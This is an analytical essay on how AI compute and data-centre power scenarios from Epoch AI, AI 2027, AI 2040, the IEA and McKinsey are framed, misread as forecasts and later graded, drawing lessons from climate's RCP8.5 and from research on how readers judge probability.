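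Errors in earlier estimates probably help explain why the two remaining sites haven't reached 1 GW. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* projects no growth beyond the present 636 MW of IT power, which is under 1 GW of facility power even with the higher ratio, so the original estimate of the site's size was probably too high. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* projects 1,022 MW of IT power in the third quarter of 2028. Some of the change there is due to an April 2026 correction, in which Epoch AI removed several buildings it had wrongly counted as AI data centres.

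Abilene may have been even later than the table suggests. The building permits for its third and fourth buildings had given a date of March. Epoch AI estimates that they opened on 23 May 2026, but Cleanview, citing a press release by the developer, reported in June that they still weren't online.

Epoch AI also forecast dates for two larger sites, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana.

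| | Forecast in November 2025 | Latest record |
|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin, first phase | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, complete | September 2027 | May 2028 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, final computing power | 5M H100e | 4.5M H100e |
| Hyperion, first phase | January 2028 | January 2028 |
| Hyperion, final computing power | 5M H100e | 4.1M H100e |

The first building at Microsoft's Fairwater campus was only a few weeks late, but the completion date for the whole campus has slipped by eight months because Microsoft redesigned the rest of it. Modellers who discount schedules for ordinary construction delays would not have anticipated the redesign. Workers were still levelling the ground for nine new buildings in May 2026, and Epoch AI estimates the completion date by adding its average building time of two years to that month.

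Hyperion's forecast date is still January 2028, but this doesn't yet show that the forecast is accurate, because the date comes from a Meta blog post and the site still had no computing power in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* reports that two buildings had finished roofs in April. Buildings usually open 150 days after that stage, which would have been September, but the site's power stations weren't due until December. Meta says Hyperion will eventually reach 5 GW. Epoch AI finds no concrete evidence of that much at this site and projects 1.6 GW of IT power, close to the 1.8 GW that Meta requests from the grid in its plans.

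A forecast for a whole year can be accurate even when a project runs a few months late. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have the computing power of 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026. The site passed 1 GW about four months late but had nearly 1.5 million by the end of November.

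## Conventions that mark a scenario as conditional

Epoch AI forecasts when data centres will open, and anyone can check those forecasts once the dates arrive. The projection of a 2e29 FLOP training run by the end of 2027, however, comes from a scenario in which the US government first starts a national AI project. If a headline gives the number without that condition, readers can't tell that it isn't a forecast.

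Scenario writers use several conventions to mark a scenario as conditional, but they have no agreed set. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published scenarios for advanced AI in 2025 and cites a literature review which found that foresight for technology governance still lacks standard frameworks. The Centre borrowed parts of its method from the IPCC's climate scenarios and Shell's energy scenarios.

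### Statements of purpose

Berg and Ho write that their post on an "AI Manhattan Project" neither recommends nor predicts such a project. They also say they assume ample investment and political support, so their arithmetic doesn't depend on whether Congress would pay for it. But the disclaimer doesn't cover their claims that a project with that budget could finish the training run by the end of 2027 and that power wouldn't stop it. Critics can dispute both claims even if no project ever starts.

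The AI Futures Project calls Plan A, the main scenario of AI 2040, "a recommendation, not a prediction", though one "plausible enough to aim for". But Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told 80,000 Hours that everything except the key recommendations is a prediction of what would happen if governments followed them. By this rule, the scenario's cap on production is a recommendation, while its figure of 60 billion H100e of world compute in 2034 is a prediction of what companies would build under the cap.

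Some details are harder to classify as recommendations or guesses. Hamamoto reports in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) that in the scenario's 2032, American adults each receive $45,000 from the fees for compute and robot permits, while people abroad receive only $1,200 on average. Kokotajlo says that the team recommends a dividend with some foreign aid, but that the ratio is a guess at what politicians would accept. He would prefer equal payments in the long run. A reader who relied on the general label would think he recommended the gap. He admits that the team could have distinguished its recommendations from its guesses more clearly, and points to a supplement on the plan's assumptions.

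The same team's earlier scenario, AI 2027, has a similar year-by-year format but the opposite purpose. Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun that it was his best attempt at actually guessing what would happen. Readers can't infer the purpose from the format, so each document has to state it.

### Confidence labels

Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027 has a status line at the top of each section. Four of the five sections are labelled "uncertain but informed". The other, on how a leading company divides its compute among training, experiments and other uses, is labelled "a best guess not an informed forecast". Without these labels, a reader might assume that all the tables rest on equally good evidence.

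However, the section labels don't show when a forecast depends on a guess from another section. The guesswork section assumes that the leading company will use 6% of its compute to run AI researchers in 2027. The following section, presented as an informed forecast, uses that 6% to calculate that the company could run 600,000 copies in the last quarter. At 3%, it could run half as many. The summary at the top is more careful and describes all of the last three sections as "far more conditional" on the AI 2027 story.

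The chip production forecast also uses one assumption from the story, Dean's expectation that AI will help design better chips in 2027. Removing it lowers the projected world AI power demand of 62 GW by less than 3 GW, so the "informed" label is reasonable for this forecast. A modeller can check any result this way, by removing the weakest input and seeing how much the result changes.

Dean's label "uncertain but informed" also has no numerical meaning, so nobody could show that Dean had been overconfident in using it. In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. If only half of the "likely" statements turned out to be true, critics could show that the IPCC had been overconfident.

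### Keeping the condition next to the number

The IEA often repeats the name of the case in the sentence that gives the number. It writes that data centres' electricity use will reach around 945 TWh by 2030 "in the Base Case", and puts the same words in chart titles. Anyone who copies the sentence or the chart also copies the label. Readers can infer from the label that other cases exist, but not what the Base Case assumes. Wording such as "if server shipments follow the industry's projections" would be more informative, though still incomplete.

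A condition stated only once can disappear within a few lines. Epoch AI introduces its work with EPRI on the power needs of training runs by asking how high those needs could go "if trends continue". In the next paragraph it concludes that the largest runs in 2030 "will likely draw 4-16 gigawatts". The second statement is a forecast, and its wide range doesn't replace the missing condition, because the range covers different rates of growth but not the possibility that companies stop making their runs larger. A safer version would be: "If training compute keeps growing about fourfold a year, the largest run in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW."

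Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) states unconditionally that the US AI sector is "on track to require at least 50 gigawatts" by 2028. "On track" implies that current growth continues, and "at least" makes the figure a minimum, although demand could be lower if investment slowed. Anthropic wanted the government to remove regulatory obstacles to new data centres, and a minimum makes the need look more certain than a conditional estimate would.

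Using "would" instead of "will" also helps mark a scenario as conditional, since "will" suits a forecast. "Could" is vaguer, because it may mean that an outcome follows from the stated condition or only that nobody can rule it out.

### Rewriting a loose sentence

Dean's power estimate could easily turn into this:

"AI will need 62 GW by 2027."

A properly conditional version is longer:

"If the world's stock of AI chips grows to 100 million H100e, and new chips become as efficient as Dean assumed in April 2025, AI data centres worldwide would need about 62 GW of peak power at the end of 2027."

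| Change | What it does |
|---|---|
| "Will" becomes "if … would" | Makes clear that the figure depends on something |
| Adds the 100 million H100e | Gives the main condition. With 10 million fewer new chips, the total falls by 5.5 GW |
| Adds the efficiency of new chips | Allows for delays to Nvidia's Rubin chips, which would raise the total |
| "AI" becomes "AI data centres worldwide" | Prevents confusion with the forecast's 50 GW for the United States or 10 GW for the leading company |
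| "By 2027" becomes "at the end of 2027" | The forecast has only 29 GW a year earlier |
| Adds "peak" | Stops readers from treating 62 GW as the average draw, which would mean 543 TWh a year |
| Adds "about" | Avoids false precision. Dean's own summary rounds to 60 GW |
| Adds Dean's name and the date | Lets readers look for a newer version |

A headline has no room for all this. "62 GW if AI chips reach 100 million H100e" keeps the condition that matters most.

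The conditional sentence is also weaker than Dean's own claim. He presents his chip production figures as an informed forecast, so he expected the 100 million H100e to exist. A writer reporting his view should say that he forecast about 62 GW, so that readers can judge that forecast even if chip supply turns out differently. The conditional version suits a writer who wants to use his electricity calculation without endorsing his chip forecast.

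### Names and numbers of branches

A scenario's name can describe what changed or imply a judgement about it. The IEA's "High Efficiency" names the input that differs from the Base Case. "Lift-Off" and "Headwinds" are less informative, since each scenario combines changes in demand and supply. Their names also suggest success and difficulty, though a grid planner might well prefer the slower growth in Headwinds.

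*The AI Power Surge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, names its three branches after past booms. Rapid growth lasts two years in "Dot-Com Boom", five in "PC Explosion", and eight or more in "Second Industrial Revolution". The names are memorable, but "Dot-Com Boom" also suggests a crash. "Two years of growth", "five years" and "eight years or more" would describe the same branches without that suggestion.

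Neutral names matter less in a recommendation. AI 2040 calls its options Plan A to Plan D, plus Plan S for a shutdown. Kokotajlo explains that the D stands for "do nothing" or "default". The letters make Plan A sound like the best choice, and AI 2040 does consider it the best. The names are still confusing because they differ between the web version and the PDF. Hamamoto points out that Plan C is "Burn the Lead" in one and "The Slowdown" in the other.

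CSIS's set also has a middle branch, which readers may take for the most likely one. The IPCC's emissions scenarios of 2000 avoided this by using four storylines, a number chosen partly because an even set has no obvious centre. The IEA also has four data-centre cases, but it calls one "Base" and describes the other three as sensitivity cases, so the Base Case is still the centre.

A utility deciding on one power station needs a central figure, and if the modeller leaves out the middle branch, the utility may average the others. A middle branch does less harm if the modeller says how it was chosen and whether it is a best guess or only a reference point for the other branches.

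The Centre for Future Generations' scenario set has no middle branch because the Centre built it from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. The possible answers give 512 combinations. The Centre's researchers removed those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into roughly ten scenarios. The four exclusion rules they describe would, on their own, reduce the 512 combinations to 210.

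One of these rules removes futures in which anyone can download powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse occurs. The Centre says it left out this combination because misuse matters more for policy, "not because it is unlikely". The share of its scenarios that contain misuse therefore does not indicate how likely misuse is.

### Assumption tables and spreadsheets

A published list of assumptions lets readers replace inputs they disagree with and helps them find mistakes. Berg and Ho put their arithmetic in footnotes, and without the "utilization of 0.4" listed there, no outside reader could have worked out why their power estimate seems too low.

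The Centre's table gives a precise definition for each of its nine questions, and these definitions expose two problems in its exclusion rules:

- The rule on open-weight models is meant to remove futures without misuse. In the notation printed beside it, the rule removes futures where safeguards against misuse are insufficient, which is nearly the opposite.
- Another rule says that, without an international agreement, no developer can be a year ahead of all others while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. But both would be true if the developer in front were Chinese.

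A vaguer document might have had the same problems without anyone noticing.

A spreadsheet shows the formulas as well as the values. Dean's table doesn't show how older chips enter its total of 62 GW, but he links the full spreadsheet, where readers can look for the calculation and change it. Sharing a spreadsheet doesn't improve the assumptions, and a large model can discourage people from checking it. The most useful combination is probably a short table of the main inputs and a link to the full spreadsheet.

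### Version dates

The information in a scenario can be older than its publication date suggests. The Centre for Future Generations gives April 2025 as the cutoff for its content, after eight months of work. Some of the text is older still, since it refers to "the upcoming US administration", which had taken office that January.

AI 2040 first appeared on 9 July 2026, and Hamamoto found corrections and updates in its changelog as late as 23 September, so anyone who quotes a number from it should give the date of the version.

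The year in a scenario's title can reflect an estimate that its author has since revised. According to Hamamoto, when the writing of AI 2027 started, Kokotajlo saw roughly even odds of AI development going at least as fast as that date implies. By the time the team finished, his median for human-level AI was 2028, and his co-authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. The "2030" in AI 2040's default path is the equivalent estimate from another author, Thomas Larsen. The move from 2027 to 2030 therefore partly reflects a change of author, so it doesn't show that the team's view shifted by three years.

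### Charts

A chart can put running data centres, company announcements and a modeller's assumptions on the same line. Epoch AI's supercomputer data separates some of these by recording a status for each site. It lists a 3 GW cluster in South Korea as "Planned" for 2028, with a note that its computing power is "a very rough estimate". The news report behind the entry, however, gave the capacity as "up to 3 gigawatts". If a chart showed this site with the same dot as xAI's Colossus 2, it would look like a measured system three times the size of the largest one running in September 2026.

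A clearer chart would use a different mark for each kind of evidence:

| Kind of figure | Example | How to draw it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 618 MW at Stargate's Abilene site, confirmed by Oracle | Filled dot |
| Estimated | 824 MW at the same site from November 2026 | Filled dot with an error bar |
| Announced | 3 GW in South Korea in 2028 | Hollow dot |
| Hypothetical | 62 GW worldwide at the end of 2027 | Dashed line with the condition written on it |

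The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) usually draws a vertical line between history and projections on its charts. This works for data that government surveys have measured, but the IEA notes "substantial uncertainty" about how much electricity data centres use today. A solid line up to the present and a dashed one afterwards would therefore make the past look better known than it is.

A shaded band needs a label stating that it assumes the main condition of its scenario branch. Without one, readers may take the band for the full range of possible futures.

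### The dispute over probabilities

The most contested question is whether scenarios should be assigned probabilities. Climate researchers argued about this after the IPCC published its emissions scenarios without probabilities in 2000.

Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist, objected in *What Is 'Dangerous' Climate Change?* (2001) to presenting scenarios without probabilities. He argued that policymakers have to know whether an extreme outcome is a serious risk or a remote possibility, and that if experts don't give probabilities, users will make up their own, usually with less knowledge.

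Giving each scenario equal weight can produce arbitrary probabilities, as the IEA's data-centre cases show. Two of the four have electricity use above 1,000 TWh in 2035, so a reader who weights them equally gets a 50% chance of passing that level. If the IEA added another low case, the same reader would get 40%, although nothing about AI or electricity had changed.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the IPCC scenarios, replied in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate* (2001) that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies. Nobody can repeat the twenty-first century to count how often each kind of economy appears, so they argued that probabilities for social and economic paths would be expert opinions that looked like measurements, and would hide the uncertainty they were supposed to express.

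In *Improving the Way We Think About Projecting Future Energy Use and Emissions of Carbon Dioxide* (2008), Granger Morgan and David Keith favoured probabilities and criticised detailed storylines. Each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true. A story with ten independent steps, each 90% likely, has a 35% chance of happening in full. They preferred to start from the quantity that matters, such as total emissions, put a probability range on it, and then ask what could lead to values at either end.

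According to Hamamoto, AI 2040 calls its method "scenario scrutiny" and justifies the detail by arguing that many policy proposals turn out to be unworkable when someone tries to write a plausible, detailed story in which they succeed. This is a good reason to write the story, because a missing step is easier to notice in a full sequence of events. It doesn't answer Morgan and Keith's point about likelihood, because a detailed scenario can be a good test of whether a plan makes sense and still be very unlikely.

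For AI compute, whether to assign probabilities depends on the input. Estimates of chip sales appear every quarter, and modellers can compare past forecasts with them, so they have some basis for a probability range over the next two or three years. There is no comparable record for a treaty between the United States and China to limit AI, so Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection is much stronger there, and any probability is one person's judgement.

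### What organisations do in practice

The probability that a scenario's condition will hold is separate from the probability of a result if it does, and an organisation can give one without the other.

| Source | Probability of the condition | Uncertainty if the condition holds |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2021 climate report | None for each emissions path, though it notes that the highest ones are now considered unlikely | A likelihood range for warming on each path |
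| IEA, data-centre cases | None | Mostly a single figure for each case |
| EIA, *Annual Energy Outlook* | None | A single path for each case, with separate reviews of past errors |
| AI 2040 | A range across the authors for each plan | One author's estimates of how each plan would turn out |

On the IPCC's middle emissions path, for example, warming by the end of the century is very likely to be between 2.1 and 3.5 °C. This range describes how the climate would respond to those emissions, so the IPCC can give it without saying how likely the path is. Modellers of AI compute could likewise give a range for the electricity that 100 million H100e would need, whether or not they think that many will exist.

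The main case in the EIA's 2025 outlook includes only laws and regulations in force in December 2024. This rule is easy to check and avoids guesses about Congress, but readers shouldn't take the case as the EIA's view of the most likely future, since laws usually change.

AI 2040 estimates how likely its condition is, but sources report different numbers. The summary of Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours gives 5 to 20% for "Plan A (or something like it)". Hamamoto, who read the project's supplement comparing the plans, reports 3 to 15% across five authors, and 25 to 50% for Plan D, the race. The supplement is the better source because it defines the plans and comes from the project itself. The interview's higher range for Plan A may include similar plans or reflect a different date. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that Kokotajlo has changed his estimate since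 the launch.

The supplement also shows why the two kinds of probability need separate labels. Co-author Eli Lifland estimates that, if governments attempt Plan A from early 2029, it would have a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI and a 42% chance of leading to a great future. Multiplying the 42% by the 3 to 15% chance of adoption gives only a 1 to 6% chance that governments adopt Plan A and a great future follows. Quoting the 42% alone would make the authors sound far more optimistic than they are.

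Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, and other authors give their own. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%, while Lifland's 72% implies a 28% chance of an AI takeover. Naming the person behind each number makes it more useful, because readers can see that the numbers are individual judgements and how far those judgements differ.

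### Grading a scenario afterwards

Once the date in a scenario has passed, the first thing to check is whether the condition held.

| Condition | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Held | Close to the scenario | Evidence for the model, unless errors happened to cancel |
| Held | Far from the scenario | The model was wrong |
| Failed | Far from the scenario | The scenario was not tested |
| Failed | Close to the scenario | Still not tested, and something else produced the result |

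If the US government never starts a national AI project, the 2e29 FLOP run belongs in the third row. If private companies reach 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027 without such a project, the run belongs in the last row, and Berg and Ho shouldn't get credit for predicting it.

When a scenario's conditions hold only roughly, as is usual, a modeller can put the actual inputs into the original model and compare the new result with what happened. AI 2027 gives 40 million H100e and 29 GW for the end of 2026. Sales estimates suggest a stock of about 55 million, which would need about 40 GW at the same 725 watts per H100e. The total implied by Epoch AI's satellite data is about 44 GW. That is 15 GW above the original figure, but the larger number of chips accounts for 11 GW of the gap. The remaining 4 GW are well within the uncertainty of the satellite estimate, so there is no sign yet that Dean's figure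 for watts per chip was wrong.

Whether this excuses the scenario depends on what it was meant to show. The chip stock is an input to Dean's electricity calculation but the main result of his chip model. The calculation did well, but the chip model's growth rate was too low. Modellers should therefore say in advance which inputs are conditions. Otherwise they can defend any failed result by saying afterwards that the wrong input was only an assumption.

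The conditions also have to be observable. One of the Centre for Future Generations' nine questions is whether anyone has publicly released a model trained with more than 1e27 FLOP. Outsiders can at least estimate a model's training compute. Another question is whether researchers know a method that robustly keeps AI systems aligned with their developers' goals, even when humans can no longer judge the systems' work. Experts could disagree about that for years, so a scenario that depends on it would be very hard to grade.

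A scenario's condition can also be met in circumstances that the modeller left out of the calculation. If a war over Taiwan made the national AI project miss 2e29 FLOP, Berg and Ho's arithmetic could still be right for peacetime. They mention such a war in their post, which is fairer to readers than bringing it up after the project has fallen short.

The same problem affects the EIA's reviews of its past outlooks. They compare the main case with what happened, so the differences reflect new laws and unexpected fuel prices as well as faults in the model. The reviews are a good guide to how far outcomes tend to differ from the main case, but they don't show how accurate the model would have been with the right inputs.

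Some parts of a scenario can be checked even if its condition is never met. The plans in AI 2040 don't diverge until 2029, so its account of 2027 and 2028 doesn't depend on any agreement with China. In that account, AI is the biggest issue in the 2028 US election, and the data centres under construction that year cost twice the US military budget. Both claims can be checked by the end of 2028, even if no president ever proposes Plan A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he expects events to move somewhat faster than the scenario describes.

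## How scenarios come to be read as predictions

People usually drop a scenario's condition gradually, through small changes in wording. Someone puts a year in a title, a director leaves out the name of the case, or a journalist writes "predicts" instead of "projects". In the best-documented examples, the people who produced the scenario made the first change themselves.

### The year in AI 2027's title

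In AI 2027, AI systems become good enough at programming in 2027 to speed up AI research, and far exceed human abilities by early 2028. Many readers assumed from the title that the authors were confident about the year. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

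The most likely year, or mode, is the single year with the highest probability. The median is the date by which there is a 50% chance that the event has happened. The two differ when a distribution is skewed, and forecasts of AI usually are, because a breakthrough can come only a few years earlier than expected but decades later. Here is an invented forecast:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Probability by the end of that period |
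|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 20% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | 100% |

The mode is 2027 and the median is late 2029. This forecaster could accurately call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 75% chance that the event happens after 2027 or never.

The AI 2027 team had explained most of this at launch. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that the team's median forecasts were later than 2027 and suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would probably move more slowly. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". But this explanation was in a separate blog post, while anyone who named the scenario repeated the year.

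The missing medians caused another misunderstanding when the team published new estimates. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists articles in the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers that compared the old mode with a new median. The project's own list of medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, shows how much difference this makes:

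| | Median in April 2025 | Median in January 2026 | Actual shift | Apparent shift from the title year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years | about 3.5 years |
| Eli Lifland, co-author | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years | about 7.5 years |

In the shifts, a year without a month means the middle of that year, as it does in the project's own graph. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but their comparison exaggerated the change. The project admits that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

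Some articles also attributed the date on the project's website to Kokotajlo, although it came from Lifland's settings. That date was the model's result with every input set to its median, rather than a mode or a true median. Such a result can differ a lot from the median result. Suppose a project has two independent steps that each take one year with 60% probability and five years with 40%. The median for each step is one year, so the median inputs give a total of two years. But the chance that both steps take one year is only 36%, and the median total is six years.

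AI 2027 can reasonably be read as a prediction, since Kokotajlo has called it his best guess, but not all of it is equally certain. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes a role-playing exercise that begins in the scenario's April 2027, because this is the last point that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". After that, governments may consider extreme measures. The scenario's figure of 100 million H100e is for December 2027, eight months later. That figure depends mainly on factories and orders, so politics affects it less than the rest of the story, although a war over Taiwan would affect it too.

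### What "McKinsey expects"

McKinsey's *Data center demands* is a web page presenting one chart from the firm's longer article on data-centre investment. It states that "McKinsey expects" data centres to need $6.7 trillion by 2030. The figure combines $5.2 trillion for AI, from the middle of the firm's three cases, with $1.5 trillion for other computing. The text doesn't mention the other two cases, and the middle case's name, "continued momentum", appears only in the description of the chart.

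If spending on other computing stays at $1.5 trillion, the three cases give totals of $5.2 trillion, $6.7 trillion and $9.4 trillion. A supplier deciding whether to build a factory would want to know that the lowest and highest totals differ by $4.2 trillion.

The person who wrote "expects" had some reason to, because McKinsey's original article calls the $5.2 trillion a "forecast" and says in one heading that AI demand "will require" this amount. The three cases appear well after the headline figure. McKinsey introduces the middle case only as the one "we use in this article", without explaining whether the firm considers it the most likely. A careful editor could have kept the range, but couldn't have learned from the article how likely the middle case was.

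The chart page has a separate error in its image description, which a generative AI tool helped to write. The description gives the increase in total capacity as 3.5-fold, but the total rises 2.7-fold, from 82 to 219 GW. AI capacity is what grows 3.5-fold, from 44 to 156 GW. A reader who applied that figure to the total would expect 287 GW in 2030 instead of 219 GW.

### The IEA's Base Case in the news

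The IEA published its data-centre cases in April 2025 with the name of the case beside many of the figures. The trade publication PV Tech, which covers solar power, reported them under the headline *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. The article calls the IEA's results "predictions" and only mentions a "base rate scenario" near the end. Several of the figures changed too:

| The IEA's figures | PV Tech's version |
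|---|---|
| Data centres use around 945 TWh in 2030 in the Base Case | They use "more than 945TWh" |
| Use by all data centres more than doubles, and use by AI-focused ones more than quadruples | The headline applies the doubling to AI |
| All data centres account for about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030 | AI data centres account for 3% |
| In 2035, the cases run from about 42% below the Base Case to 45% above it | Only the 45% increase appears, and it starts from the 2030 share |

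Confusing AI with all data centres is the most serious mistake, because AI-focused sites account for only about half of the Base Case total in 2030. Someone who took the 3% to cover AI alone and then added other data centres would count roughly half the total twice.

Here too, the condition was already missing from the original statement. PV Tech quotes the IEA's executive director, Fatih Birol, saying that demand from data centres "is set to more than double" over five years. Demand does more than double in the Base Case, but in the Headwinds case it rises only 1.7-fold, from 415 to about 700 TWh. Journalists tend to quote the director rather than a chart title, so labelling the charts does little good if he doesn't name the case.

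### How RCP8.5 became business as usual

The best-studied example comes from climate research. In 2011, modellers published four paths for greenhouse gases called Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). The number in each name is the extra heating of the planet in 2100, in watts per square metre. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, traces how researchers came to treat RCP8.5, the highest of the four, as the expected result of doing nothing about the climate.

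RCP8.5 was intended as a high-emissions scenario, not a prediction. Its emissions were higher than those in about 90% of the scenarios without climate policy that existed at the time. But it was the only one of the four RCPs that included no climate policy, so researchers who wanted to compare a world with policy to one without it had to use RCP8.5 if they kept to that set.

The developers' paper also described RCP8.5 as "a high-emission business as usual scenario". Keywan Riahi, the paper's lead author, meant that the scenario was at the high end of the business-as-usual range. Other researchers dropped "high-emission", and hundreds of papers called the scenario simply "business as usual". Riahi told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer.

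The RCPs were a stopgap to let climate modellers start work while others developed full descriptions of population, economic growth and technology. Those descriptions arrived in 2017, about five years late, and the delay made the problem worse. Until then, climate modellers had emissions paths without a consistent set of social assumptions, and little to help them judge which paths were more likely. Many users also didn't know about or ignored a warning in one of the papers that set up the system. It had advised against using RCP8.5 as the no-policy reference for the other three paths, because the four came from different models with different assumptions.

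In a 2020 commentary in Nature, *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that researchers should stop presenting RCP8.5 as the most likely outcome. They said it had always been a worst case and was becoming less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off. Scientific American reported their concern that the "business as usual" label could be counterproductive for policy. It also quoted the climate scientist Bob Kopp's reason for keeping the scenario, which is that researchers want to know how their models behave in a world 5 °C warmer.

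Experts disagreed on how unlikely RCP8.5 was. Hausfather cites a survey that gave it a 5% chance among futures without climate policy, and a study co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus that gave emissions a 35% chance of exceeding it by 2100. RCP8.5 isn't the expected outcome in either, which is consistent with the complaint about the label.

### The defence of RCP8.5

Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, replied that RCP8.5 was still useful. They found that its total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the actual total. They then added projected emissions under existing policies, and under policies that governments had announced but not yet introduced. According to a summary by TABLE, a research platform, RCP8.5 was the closest of the four RCPs to the resulting totals up to 2050.

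They had a good reason to use totals, since warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide emitted so far. But a change in the emissions trend shows up slowly in totals. Suppose emissions on one path grow 2% a year for 15 years, while emissions on another grow at the same rate for ten years and then stay flat. In the last year, emissions on the second path are 9% lower, but its total over the 15 years is only 2% lower. Similarly, actual emissions followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s and then flattened.

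The result also depends on which scenarios are compared. The best match among four paths can still be unlikely if the gaps between them are wide. When the same method is applied to the newer scenarios that replaced the RCPs, two lower paths are a better match for near-term emissions than the successor to RCP8.5.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Schwalm and colleagues wanted a tool for planning for risks up to mid-century, while Hausfather and Peters objected to a label that people applied to 2100. A path can be adequate for planning to mid-century but misleading when extended to 2100. Similarly, anyone who checked Dean's chip stock for 2025 but not his growth rate would have trusted his model for too long.

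### What the label cost

In April 2026, the researchers who design the next set of climate scenarios dropped emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 as implausible. In May, Donald Trump posted that the UN's climate committee had admitted its own projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!". McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, point out that the IPCC neither develops nor owns these scenarios, and that a scenario isn't a forecast that can fail in this way. But Hausfather told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was "a reasonable criticism" that people had too often treated RCP8.5 as business as usual.

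The label also distorts estimates of what policy has achieved. The new medium scenario has 2.8 °C of warming by 2100. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) compare this with the average of the published scenarios without new climate policy, about 3.5 °C, and get a reduction of 0.7 °C. They stress that nobody can know the true baseline. Still, using RCP8.5 as the baseline would wrongly credit climate policy and cheaper clean energy with a reduction of 1.7 °C, more than twice as much.

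The ten-year delay in *AI 2040* depends on its baseline in the same way. If the default date were 2035, close to Lifland's January 2026 median forecast for AGI, the treaty would cause a delay of only about five years.

### What experiments suggest about readers

People may also think a scenario is more likely simply because they have pictured it. John Carroll tested this in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978). Before the 1976 US presidential election, he asked some participants to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, imagining the result of a college football team's coming season also affected participants' expectations.

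Readers of a month-by-month story about data centres have to do much the same. But Carroll measured opinions straight after the exercise, and participants may have guessed what he hoped to find. The experiments don't show how long the effect lasts, or whether it holds for people who know the chip industry well.

The evidence on added detail is stronger. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman report a test with 115 participants at a 1982 forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations.

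| Event | Average estimate for the event alone | Average estimate with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US–Soviet relations | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The version with a cause can't be more likely than the version without one, because every future with an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean) was higher when a cause was included, by a factor of 3.4 for the first event and 1.6 for the second, where the added cause was a sharp rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the second effect was smaller because forecasters already think of oil prices when they hear about oil consumption.

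One objection to experiments of this kind is that people take the short version to mean "without an invasion". That is less of a problem here because each forecaster saw only one of the two versions. Readers of a compute scenario also see only one version. "AI data centres need 60 GW by the end of 2027" may sound doubtful on its own, and more convincing after a story in which China steals an American model and the US government speeds up construction. The story gives a reason for the 60 GW, but the whole scenario comes true only if those two events happen as well.

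Drawing a range around the bold line on a chart doesn't necessarily help. In *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users and the Impact of Visualizations* (2013), Sonia Savelli and Susan Joslyn showed some non-experts a weather forecast with a graphic of the range that had an 80% chance of containing the temperature. Roughly a third of them mistook the two ends of the range for the day's high and low, even though a key explained the graphic. People who got the same range in words rarely made this mistake.

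Readers could misread a band around 62 GW in a similar way, taking the top for the data centres' peak draw and the bottom for their average. Leaving out the range would be worse, because Savelli and Joslyn also found that people made better judgements with ranges than with single values. Writing "between 45 and 80 GW, depending on chip sales" next to the band would probably prevent most of the confusion.

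Readers can also misread probability words such as "very likely". For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por gave 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report. The volunteers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they had its definitions. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), by Budescu and other colleagues, found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages. Putting numbers next to the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought readers closer to the intended meaning but didn't fully correct the misreading.

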